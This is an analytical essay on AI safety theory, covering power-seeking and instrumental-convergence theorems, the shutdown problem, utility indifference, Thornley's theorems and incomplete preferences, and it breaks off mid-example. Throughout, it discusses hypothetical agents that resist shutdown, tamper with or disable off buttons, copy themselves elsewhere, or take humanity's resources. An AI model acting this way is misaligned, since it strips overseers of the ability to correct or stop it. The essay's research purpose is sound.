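But this depends on the agent's preference for 1s, which the theorems do not require. Suppose instead that the agent gets utility K if h ends as 1010, and nothing from h otherwise. Leaving h alone is then worth K + 2 and burning all of it is worth 4, so the agent leaves people alone whenever K is greater than 2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since Δ is K and energy from h raises the number of 1s in g from two to four, a gain of 2. Above this threshold, the theorem no longer applies.

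The model therefore supports the fear of takeover only if we also assume that the agent will care too little about people, or care about them in the wrong way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue for this on the grounds that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but none of their theorems proves that independence. They also accept that we could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal with the right incentives towards inhabited regions, or by not building powerful maximisers at all.

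Thorstad suggests a simple safeguard in which the agent estimates the probability p that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiplies the act's utility by p. For an agent otherwise indifferent to h, burning the region is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If p is 0.1 for burning and 1 for leaving it alone, the scores become 0.4 and 2, and h survives. If burning were worth 100, it would still score higher, 10 to 2. Thorstad also suggests multiplying by p², which would lower burning's score from 10 to 1, or ruling out any act with a low p. All of these safeguards need an agent that estimates p accurately and uses it, so the difficulty becomes training such an agent.

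The model gives a more persuasive reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would ignore us just because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. An agent that can harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt may still want the Earth's energy if taking it yields more than it uses. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other biomass hold about 100 million. But the agent would also have to use resources to overcome human resistance. The model can handle other agents only by assuming that its agent can already predict the results of its actions.

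### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad extends the distinction between what would help agents and what they will pursue into a ladder of three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- **Goal realisation:** Certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
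- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** They are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Most people sometimes pursue power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly for fear of failing and partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing. Yet arguments for AI catastrophe often move quickly from the claim that AI will seek some power to the claim that it will try to take control from people. For example, Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. This is easier to defend than a claim about all goals, but it still assumes that an agent will try to disempower humanity if doing so is useful for its goals.

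Thorstad criticizes the theorems for "premise shifting", which means proving something other than what the argument for catastrophe needs. For example, Turner and colleagues' shutdown result helps answer the objection that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model makes it likely, at most, that an agent will find some worthwhile transfer of resources out of the region where people live. Governments regularly transfer resources between regions, but a catastrophe would require a transfer large enough to leave humanity permanently powerless.

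This is a fair description of what the proofs establish, but it understates how much shutdown matters. An agent that resists an order to shut down has already taken one decision away from people, whatever its goal. If people keep trying to shut it down, it may need much more control to stay on. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents thought they had to disempower humanity completely to avoid shutdown. Whether they would think so depends on the alternatives, since an agent might find it easier to copy itself somewhere else or to stay so useful that nobody wants to turn it off.

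The preference for keeping options open does not show that agents would take control from people either. Gallow, who also found such a preference, argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

### Power to act and power over people

"Disempowerment" can also mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

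- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** People lose the ability to build flourishing lives, for example because they can't get food or form relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Domination always has a victim, but gaining the ability to get things done, which Bales calls "power-to", need not. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. The instrumental convergence thesis and POWER are both about power-to, so anyone who argues that people must lose power because AI will gain it is using the word in two senses. Thorstad adds that an agent which values being off above everything else could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, by shutting itself down, which would not dominate, incapacitate or disenfranchise anyone.

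Bales then considers what else would have to be true for AI power to disempower people. An agent might want control over people so that it could use their labour or stop them from interfering. But it would have to be strong enough to control them yet weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their interference. Force would also have to serve the agent better than trade. People might respond to an attack by trying to shut the system down, with help from other AI systems, so an agent without a decisive advantage could do better by paying them.

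Resources offer a more direct route. An agent can acquire them harmlessly, say by inventing a better way to mine, but it can also steal them or use up a limited supply. How far it goes depends on the scope of its goal. A system advising on one share trade within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation. A system that wants to make as much money as possible, with no deadline, has much more reason to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is like the second system, because it always wants more 1s. Their example therefore assumes the kind of goal that makes a takeover most likely. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

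### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney takes a position between the theorems' defenders and their critics. In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. By planning ahead, it can choose among lotteries over those outcomes, and its power is its ability to bring about a wide range of them.

The agent maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its utility function. Tarsney assumes only that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, that no range of functions is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Unlike in Gallow's model, the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney then compares four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

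| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than the weaker one |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Certain |
| More lotteries, but only after swapping some outcomes | At least as likely as the weaker one |
| Room to shift the odds in any direction, but only after swapping some outcomes | More likely than the weaker one |

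If money, energy and computing power help with every goal, they could let an agent make any outcome more likely. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then accept at least a small risk to get these resources.

Survival also fits the table, with some idealisation. A dead agent faces a single lottery. If a living agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing, it loses no options by staying alive. This condition fails for the robot in the earlier examples that gets its highest reward in Off, because it can't get that reward by standing still. Tarsney's argument for survival therefore assumes that the agent doesn't care about being off as such.

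Real choices rarely fit any of the four patterns, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can cover the rest. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With a boost, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave each of the others at 1/12.

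An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the remaining one 0, so the veto is worth 1 to it and the boost about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so the veto is worth about 0.11 to it and the boost 0.25. We can't tell which ability a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about how agents come to be easy or hard to please. A better definition of power wouldn't settle the matter, because any definition that ranks the veto against the boost will fail to predict the choices of some population of random agents.

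Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming control. Convergence may not be very informative in a world where many agents hold power and seeking more is risky.

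If a full description of an outcome includes who was in charge, an agent that wants people to make their own decisions can't get what it wants by taking charge. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible once outcomes are described in enough detail.

Tarsney, like Turner and colleagues, leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza will all accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and refuse to defer, each can get their way only if the others can't stop them. The same is true of an agent that people would try to stop, so the conjecture about harm to others is plausible in that case, though unproven.

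### What a defender can still claim

A defender can avoid most of these objections by making a conditional argument. Suppose an AI system has a goal with no natural limit, gives little weight to what happens to people, and can gain more than it loses by taking the resources they depend on. Then its best plan includes taking those resources, even if it bears people no ill will.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and says we already knew that an agent which cares nothing for humanity won't treat it well. But some of the sceptics whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer denied this. The model shows that these sceptics need an argument about costs, or about what the machines will value.

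The defender can also point out that takeover doesn't have to be likely to be worrying. Tarsney says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But a random agent's preference for more power is a poor basis for such an estimate, because taking power from people would probably be difficult and failure could leave the agent much worse off. Tarsney thinks it would be more useful to calculate how often an agent would try when it was unlikely to succeed and had a lot to lose by failing. That would require a well-supported distribution over the goals such an agent might have and an estimate of what it would lose by trying.

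## What do the shutdown theorems prove?

The shutdown theorems are about what a single agent with fixed preferences will do about its own off switch, whereas the power-seeking theorems compare many possible goals. They grew out of the shutdown problem, which Thornley describes as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

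MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, doesn't interfere with its off switch because it has no information that the switch exists. The shutdown problem arises for an agent that has this information and can affect whether anybody presses the switch.

### Balancing the two outcomes

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the shutdown problem for agents that maximise expected utility. They used the shutdown button as a small model of the wider problem of building an agent that lets people correct it, and did not expect engineers to fit real machines with one.

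In the model, the agent acts, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The designers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. After a press, the agent shuts down because that maximizes U_S. Before a press, it may try to cause or prevent one, depending on which case gives it higher expected utility.

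Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 0.5 chance that people will press the button. By sacrificing 1 unit of normal work, the agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. If shutting down is worth c, its options are worth:

- Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- Preventing a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- Causing a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The agent does better to prevent a press than to leave the button alone when c is below 7.75, and better to cause one when c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist whenever an agent can give up some utility to change the chance of a press. Between the thresholds, the agent leaves the button alone only because it would have to give up utility to tamper with it. If tampering takes 0.1 units of utility instead of 1, this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If it takes none, c has to be exactly 10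 for the agent to have no reason to tamper.

The right value of c also changes as the agent works. If the agent learns that its normal work will now be worth 20, a shutdown payoff of 10 is much too low. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery.

### Utility indifference and its faults

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the explosives or of the person, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the shutdown button by adding a correction f to the shutdown payoff. If the agent's first action is a, then

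U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the button is pressed. In the example, leaving the button alone now scores 10 and either kind of tampering scores 9. The agent still shuts down after a press, because by then f(a) is a constant and can't affect its choice.

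Before anyone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. This causes two faults. The first is that the agent won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the button is worth 10 to it, and software that stops the machines when someone presses the button is worth 9.99. The agent writes the version that ignores the button, however low the U_S score is for machines that keep running after a shutdown.

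The other fault is that the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 if a tossed coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 in expectation. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

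Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would happen if the button were not pressed might solve the news problem. The building-site problem looks harder to them, because the correction that removes the agent's incentive to tamper also compensates it for losing the ability to shut down. They knew of no utility function that met all their requirements, including the requirement that any new agents the system builds also obey shutdown commands.

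### From preferences to tampering

Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise expected utility. The First Theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

- Leave: it leaves the button to people, and believes they will press it with probability g.
- Prevent: it tries to stop them, which lowers the probability to f.
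- Cause: it tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to h. Thorstad calls this action Press.

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise, it carries on. The three actions change only how likely each result is, not what happens after it.

That last requirement excludes many ordinary ways of affecting shutdown. An agent that does good work makes people less likely to switch it off, and in an online discussion Thornley agreed with a critic that we don't want agents to keep the chance of shutdown constant in every situation. A reader of John Wentworth's post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raised a less clear case, in which an AI that makes money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The AI could be doing its job or bribing its owner to leave it on. The First Theorem doesn't cover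 this case, because the stipend also changes what happens if the AI stays on, so the theorem can't be used to predict what an agent would do in such cases.

The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: whether the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, for each action and each state that might follow, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
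- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- Transitivity, in the sense already defined for weak preference.
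- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Let P be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and let U be the lottery it expects if nobody does. The theorem is that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the probability of a press is 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause, and the agent prefers U to P.

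1. There are really three versions of U, one for each action, and likewise three of P. The versions differ only in which action the agent took, and it doesn't care about that. So it is indifferent between the three versions of U, and between the three versions of P.
2. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers U to P in one version prefers it in all of them, including the version that follows Leave.
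3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 0.9 chance of the Leave version of U, with P otherwise, to a 0.5 chance.
4. Prevent gives it a 0.9 chance of the Prevent version of U. It is indifferent between this lottery and the 0.9 lottery in step 3, because only indifferent parts have changed places. By Transitivity, it prefers what Prevent gives to what Leave gives, and the same reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause.
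5. By Backward Induction, the agent takes these lotteries to be the results of its actions. Thornley assumes throughout that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so it chooses Prevent.

Option Set Independence makes it possible to compare lotteries two at a time and apply the results to a choice among three. For an agent that prefers P to U, the same steps lead to Cause.

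Thorstad's restatement of Better Chances is too weak to support the conclusion. It only requires an agent that weakly prefers X to Y to weakly prefer the higher chance of X. An agent that ranks lotteries by their best possible outcome meets this weaker condition and the other five. But it is indifferent between a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of staying on, so it has no reason to choose Prevent over Leave.

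The six conditions don't include completeness, so an agent can meet them all whether it has a preferential gap between U and P or is indifferent between them. In both cases, the agent has no preference among the three actions. It might therefore pick at random instead of choosing Leave, so Thornley wants people to make tampering at least slightly worse for the agent.

### Ten coins or eleven

The First Theorem applies only to an agent that prefers one state of the button to the other. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Its conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent meets them and lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y. Then it ranks any lottery that it ranks above X above Y as well, and any lottery that it ranks below X below Y as well. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

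Suppose an agent prefers 11 coins to 10, but has no preference between shutting down now and staying on to earn 10 coins. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between shutting down and earning the 10 coins.

Transitivity then implies that the agent strictly prefers 11 coins to shutdown. It weakly prefers 11 coins to 10, and 10 coins to shutdown, so it weakly prefers 11 coins to shutdown. If it also weakly preferred shutdown to 11 coins, it would weakly prefer 10 coins to 11, because it weakly prefers 10 coins to shutdown. But that contradicts our assumption that it strictly prefers 11 coins to 10. Similarly, if it prefers 10 coins to 9, it prefers shutdown to 9 coins.

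An agent with a preferential gap can lack a preference at all three levels:

| Coins earned by staying on | Agent with complete preferences | Agent with a gap at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Prefers shutdown | No preference |
| 10 | Indifferent | No preference |
| 11 | Prefers staying on | No preference |

The agent with the gap still prefers 11 coins to 10 and 10 to 9. It doesn't violate Transitivity, because it has no weak preference in either direction between shutdown and any number of coins, so no chain of preferences connects shutdown to the coins.

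The First Theorem implies that, in a shutdown-influencing state, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions and has the complete preferences in the table will choose Cause if it expects 9 coins and Prevent if it expects 11. Thornley compares the point of indifference to a knife edge. Soares and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to choose a shutdown payoff, but Thornley derives it without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

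An agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by violating a condition other than Completeness. Utility indifference corrects the agent's utilities so that shutdown is always as good as what the agent expects to get if left on. If the agent expects to earn 10 coins, shutdown becomes as good as 10 coins, and if it expects 11, shutdown becomes as good as 11. How the agent ranks shutdown against 10 coins therefore depends on whether 11 coins are available, which violates Option Set Independence.

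A single preferential gap isn't enough to make an agent neutral about shutdown. An agent could have no preference between shutdown and either 10 or 11 coins but still prefer 1,000 coins to shutdown. It would then have a reason to tamper once it expected to earn 1,000. The gap removes the incentive completely only if it covers every amount the agent might expect to earn.

Thornley uses an example to show that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference between a short trajectory and a long one. The agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a trajectory of either length, and it always prefers more facts when the lengths are the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can rank each short trajectory equally with at most one long trajectory, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30.

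If there were 100 levels of success instead of six, the agent could lack a preference in at most 1% of the pairs. So an agent that distinguishes more finely between good and bad work can be neutral in a smaller share of pairs, and people want an agent that makes those distinctions. The percentage doesn't measure how often a real agent would have a reason to tamper, because the agent might face some pairs much more often than others.

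### What a patient agent will pay

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can tamper without giving anything up. Real tampering usually takes time or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. The Third Theorem concerns whether losing these resources would stop the agent from tampering.

Thornley writes a trajectory as a row of numbers showing how well the agent achieves its goal at each timestep. For the fact-finding agent, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent discovers 6 facts, then 2, and shuts down at the third timestep. The theorem's conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown.

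The theorem also requires the agent to be patient. It involves four trajectories. In the table, a, b and c are sequences of numbers, i and j are the numbers at an earlier and a later timestep, e is a positive amount, and k and l set the size of the later gain or loss.

| Trajectory | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Carry on | ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ |
| Save | ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ |
| Splurge | ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ |
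| Shut down | ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ |

Patience holds for particular values if

- the agent prefers Save to Carry on, and
- it prefers Carry on to Splurge.

So the agent will give up e now to gain ke later, and it won't accept a gain of e now that costs it le later. For every set of values that meets both requirements, the theorem states that at least one of these is true:

- The agent prefers Save to Shut down.
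- The agent prefers Shut down to Splurge.

In the first case, the agent accepts a loss of e at the earlier timestep and avoids the later shutdown. In the second, it passes up a gain of e at the earlier timestep and the later shutdown happens.

By Completeness, the agent prefers Carry on to Shut down, prefers Shut down to Carry on, or is indifferent between them. If it likes Carry on at least as much as Shut down, then by Transitivity it prefers Save to Shut down, which is the first conclusion. If it likes Shut down at least as much as Carry on, it prefers Shut down to Splurge, which is the second. Both of these conclusions hold for an indifferent agent, but neither need hold for an agent with a preferential gap between Carry on and Shut down.

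In Thornley's example, the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at timestep 2 to discovering 50 at timestep 1, and doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or spends one timestep discovering nothing first. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. If it could avoid a shutdown at timestep 2 by spending all the resources it would have used to discover 50 facts at timestep 1, it would.

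A more patient agent would give up more to stay on. For example, consider an agent that maximises the discounted number of facts it discovers and expects to discover none after shutdown. To stay on and discover 101 facts at the second timestep, it would give up to 50 facts at the first timestep if its discount rate were 0.5, up to 90 if it were 0.9 and up to 99 if it were 0.99. Developers could train less patient agents, but Thornley argues that this would generally make them less useful, and that an agent that cared only about the next timestep would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

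Because the theorem compares trajectories, it shows that a patient agent with complete preferences would sometimes make such a sacrifice in order to tamper, but not that the opportunity ever arises. Thornley suggests that overcoming a trained aversion to tampering might be one of the sacrifices the agent would make. Under Pareto Indifference, this holds only if the aversion gives the agent a worse score at the timestep when it tampers.

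Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on penalties for tampering, because a penalty encourages the agent to look for some exotic method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorems use different conditions:

| Condition | First | Second | Third |
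|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backward Induction | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Yes | No | No |
| Better Chances | Yes | No | No |
| Pareto Indifference | No | No | Yes |
| Patience | No | No | Yes |

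Together, the First and Second Theorems show that an agent cannot simultaneously meet all their conditions, distinguish between better and worse work, and remain shutdown-neutral whatever its prospects. It must fail at least one of these requirements, but the proofs don't determine which. Concluding that a safe and useful agent must have incomplete preferences requires a separate argument that it needs to meet the other conditions.

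The theorems also treat seeking shutdown as a failure, which not everyone accepts. Thornley thinks an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed is less useful, especially if it misbehaves to get it pressed. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this problem is not so serious and that an AI that wants to shut down could be fairly safe. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since we might want it to encourage people to switch it off if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

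Thorstad also points out that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down could convince an agent that staying on would be disastrous. It would then prefer P to U, and the First Theorem would predict that it chooses Cause. The theorem can therefore describe an agent that resists shutdown or one that shuts itself down on request, depending on what the agent believes and wants.

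The proofs don't show which conditions a trained system meets. Finding out would take experiments, such as checking whether an agent that chooses at random between shutting down and earning 10 coins still chooses at random when it could earn 11.

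## Must a competent agent have complete preferences?

Thornley's Second and Third Theorems assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps. This helps designers only if an agent can have such gaps and still be competent. The main argument that it can't is that it may accept a series of trades that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with.

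### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the agent must know in advance what decisions it faces. Otherwise the agent might lose money only because it was badly informed.

One of Thornley's examples of a preferential gap is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent owns the egg, has no preference between the egg and the album, and would still have none if one of them came with a dollar more or less. It knows that it will get two offers:

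1. It can swap the egg for the album.
2. If it does, it can then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg.

The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it has a gap between the egg and the album and another between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It might therefore trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since neither trade goes against its preferences. It would then have the egg and one dollar less than if it had made no trades. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would refuse the second trade, because it would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar.

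This pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences. Omohundro's traveller prefers the next city at every stop, so its preferences compel each move, but nothing compels the agent with the egg to trade. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer, it keeps the egg half the time, ends up with the album a quarter of the time, and wastes a dollar a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and accepts that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up with an egg in place of an album.

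Gustafsson still thinks the possible loss counts against the agent. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, then either one of the choices or the preferences behind them must be irrational. The second choice can't be irrational, because by then the agent can no longer have the egg for free, and a rational agent decides only between the options it still has. The argument therefore has to assume something about choice as well as foresight, namely that options the agent has already passed up should make no difference to what it does next.

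### What the coherence theorems say

For years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none proves this claim.

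| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't require completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Completeness is one of the axioms |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have a similar representation | They don't mention dominated strategies |
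| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can face a sure loss | They concern beliefs and put no limits on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns beliefs too |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

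Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooks completeness by treating any transitive set of preferences as a ranking of all options. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also assume completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences either.

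Several readers objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. They used the term for any proof that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley accepted that such theorems might exist, but did not accept that they show advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

One critic tried to supply the missing theorem by arguing that when an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction the money pump requires, and the agent has no grounds to object. Another reader replied that someone can lack a preference between two goods and still prefer not to lose money. This reply seems right, because the pump works only on agents that accept any trade they don't actively dislike, and lacking a preference doesn't commit an agent to accepting every such trade.

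### Two rules that stop the pump

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. If it is then offered the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album, it refuses, because it likes that option less than the egg.

The rule never makes an agent with foresight and transitive preferences act against those preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. Suppose also that the agent prefers B to C, so the rule would force it to take the option it likes less. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. It would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, so it would not have given up A.

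The rule violates Gustafsson's assumption that past options shouldn't matter. Thornley responds that designers don't need to settle whether this is irrational, because they need only an agent that can make a plan and stick to it, which is clearly possible. This is a good reply for someone building an agent, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will do if nobody has designed it to follow the rule.

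Petersen (2023) turned the idea into a formal result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each decision, the agent discards every plan it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan, unless it likes that plan less than one it could have followed earlier.

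At the first offer, the agent has three plans: keep the egg (A), swap once for the album (B), or swap twice and end up with the egg minus a dollar (A−). It discards the third plan because A− is worse than A, and it may follow either of the others. If it swaps once, it has no preference between B and A− at the second offer, but it rejects A− because A was available earlier. It can therefore end up with the egg or the album, but never with the egg minus a dollar.

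Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The result covers agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that reason backwards from their last decision. For the latter, it holds even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also shows that these agents can still lose without the part of the rule about earlier options. The preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. Petersen's paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

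The economists Cubitt and Sugden had already shown more generally, in *On money pumps* (2001), that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions without being vulnerable to a money pump. An agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation.

### Would the agent bind itself?

An agent with incomplete preferences might have a reason to complete them even if it can already avoid losses. John Wentworth used to defend incomplete preferences. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, and won't trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom. Such an agent is like a committee whose members, the subagents, must all agree to a trade.

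Wentworth and David Lorell retracted this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Nate Soares had convinced Wentworth that an agent with incomplete preferences follows a dominated strategy. The agent could make its preferences more complete, through a contract, a commitment or by changing them directly, and get better results even by its original preferences.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades a two-member committee will be offered. One trade is worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. Whichever trade comes up, the member who would lose from it vetoes it, so both get 0. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so both want the agreement. A committee that keeps to it behaves like an agent that adds up the two members' utilities, and that agent has complete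 preferences.

In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth applied this reasoning to shutdown. If one subagent cares about what happens if somebody presses the button, and the other about what happens if nobody does, they could make a similar bargain. The agent would then cause the button to be pressed when that was especially good for the first subagent, and prevent it from being pressed when that was especially good for the second.

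The committee makes the bargain only because it judges gambles by each member's average. It doesn't prefer either possible result, (3, −1) or (−1, 3), to getting nothing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle called Negative Dominance that would forbid preferring such a gamble. Roughly, an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A committee that followed this principle would have no reason to make the bargain.

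But the same paper proves that, if the range of options is rich enough, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence. Independence requires that an agent which prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is identical. Someone designing such an agent therefore has to give up one of two principles that both look reasonable.

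Petersen replied to Wentworth that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality has nothing to gain by changing its preferences, because no other plan would predictably do better by its own standard. The same is true of the committee. If it compared whole plans before the coin toss, it would see that refusing both trades was worse for everyone than accepting both, and it would rule out that plan without changing anyone's preferences. But it would then accept trades it used to veto. So Petersen's reply shows that the agent can keep its preferences, but not whether they still affect what it does.

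### Is there still a gap in the behaviour?

Wentworth argued that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. That an AI system could have chosen a different plan would be little comfort to people who want to switch it off, because they care about what it does.

The objection has some force, as an example with coins shows. Suppose an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. It can shut down after three steps with 10 coins, or it can give up that option and choose later between two others:

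- shutting down after three steps with 9 coins
- shutting down after four steps with 5 coins

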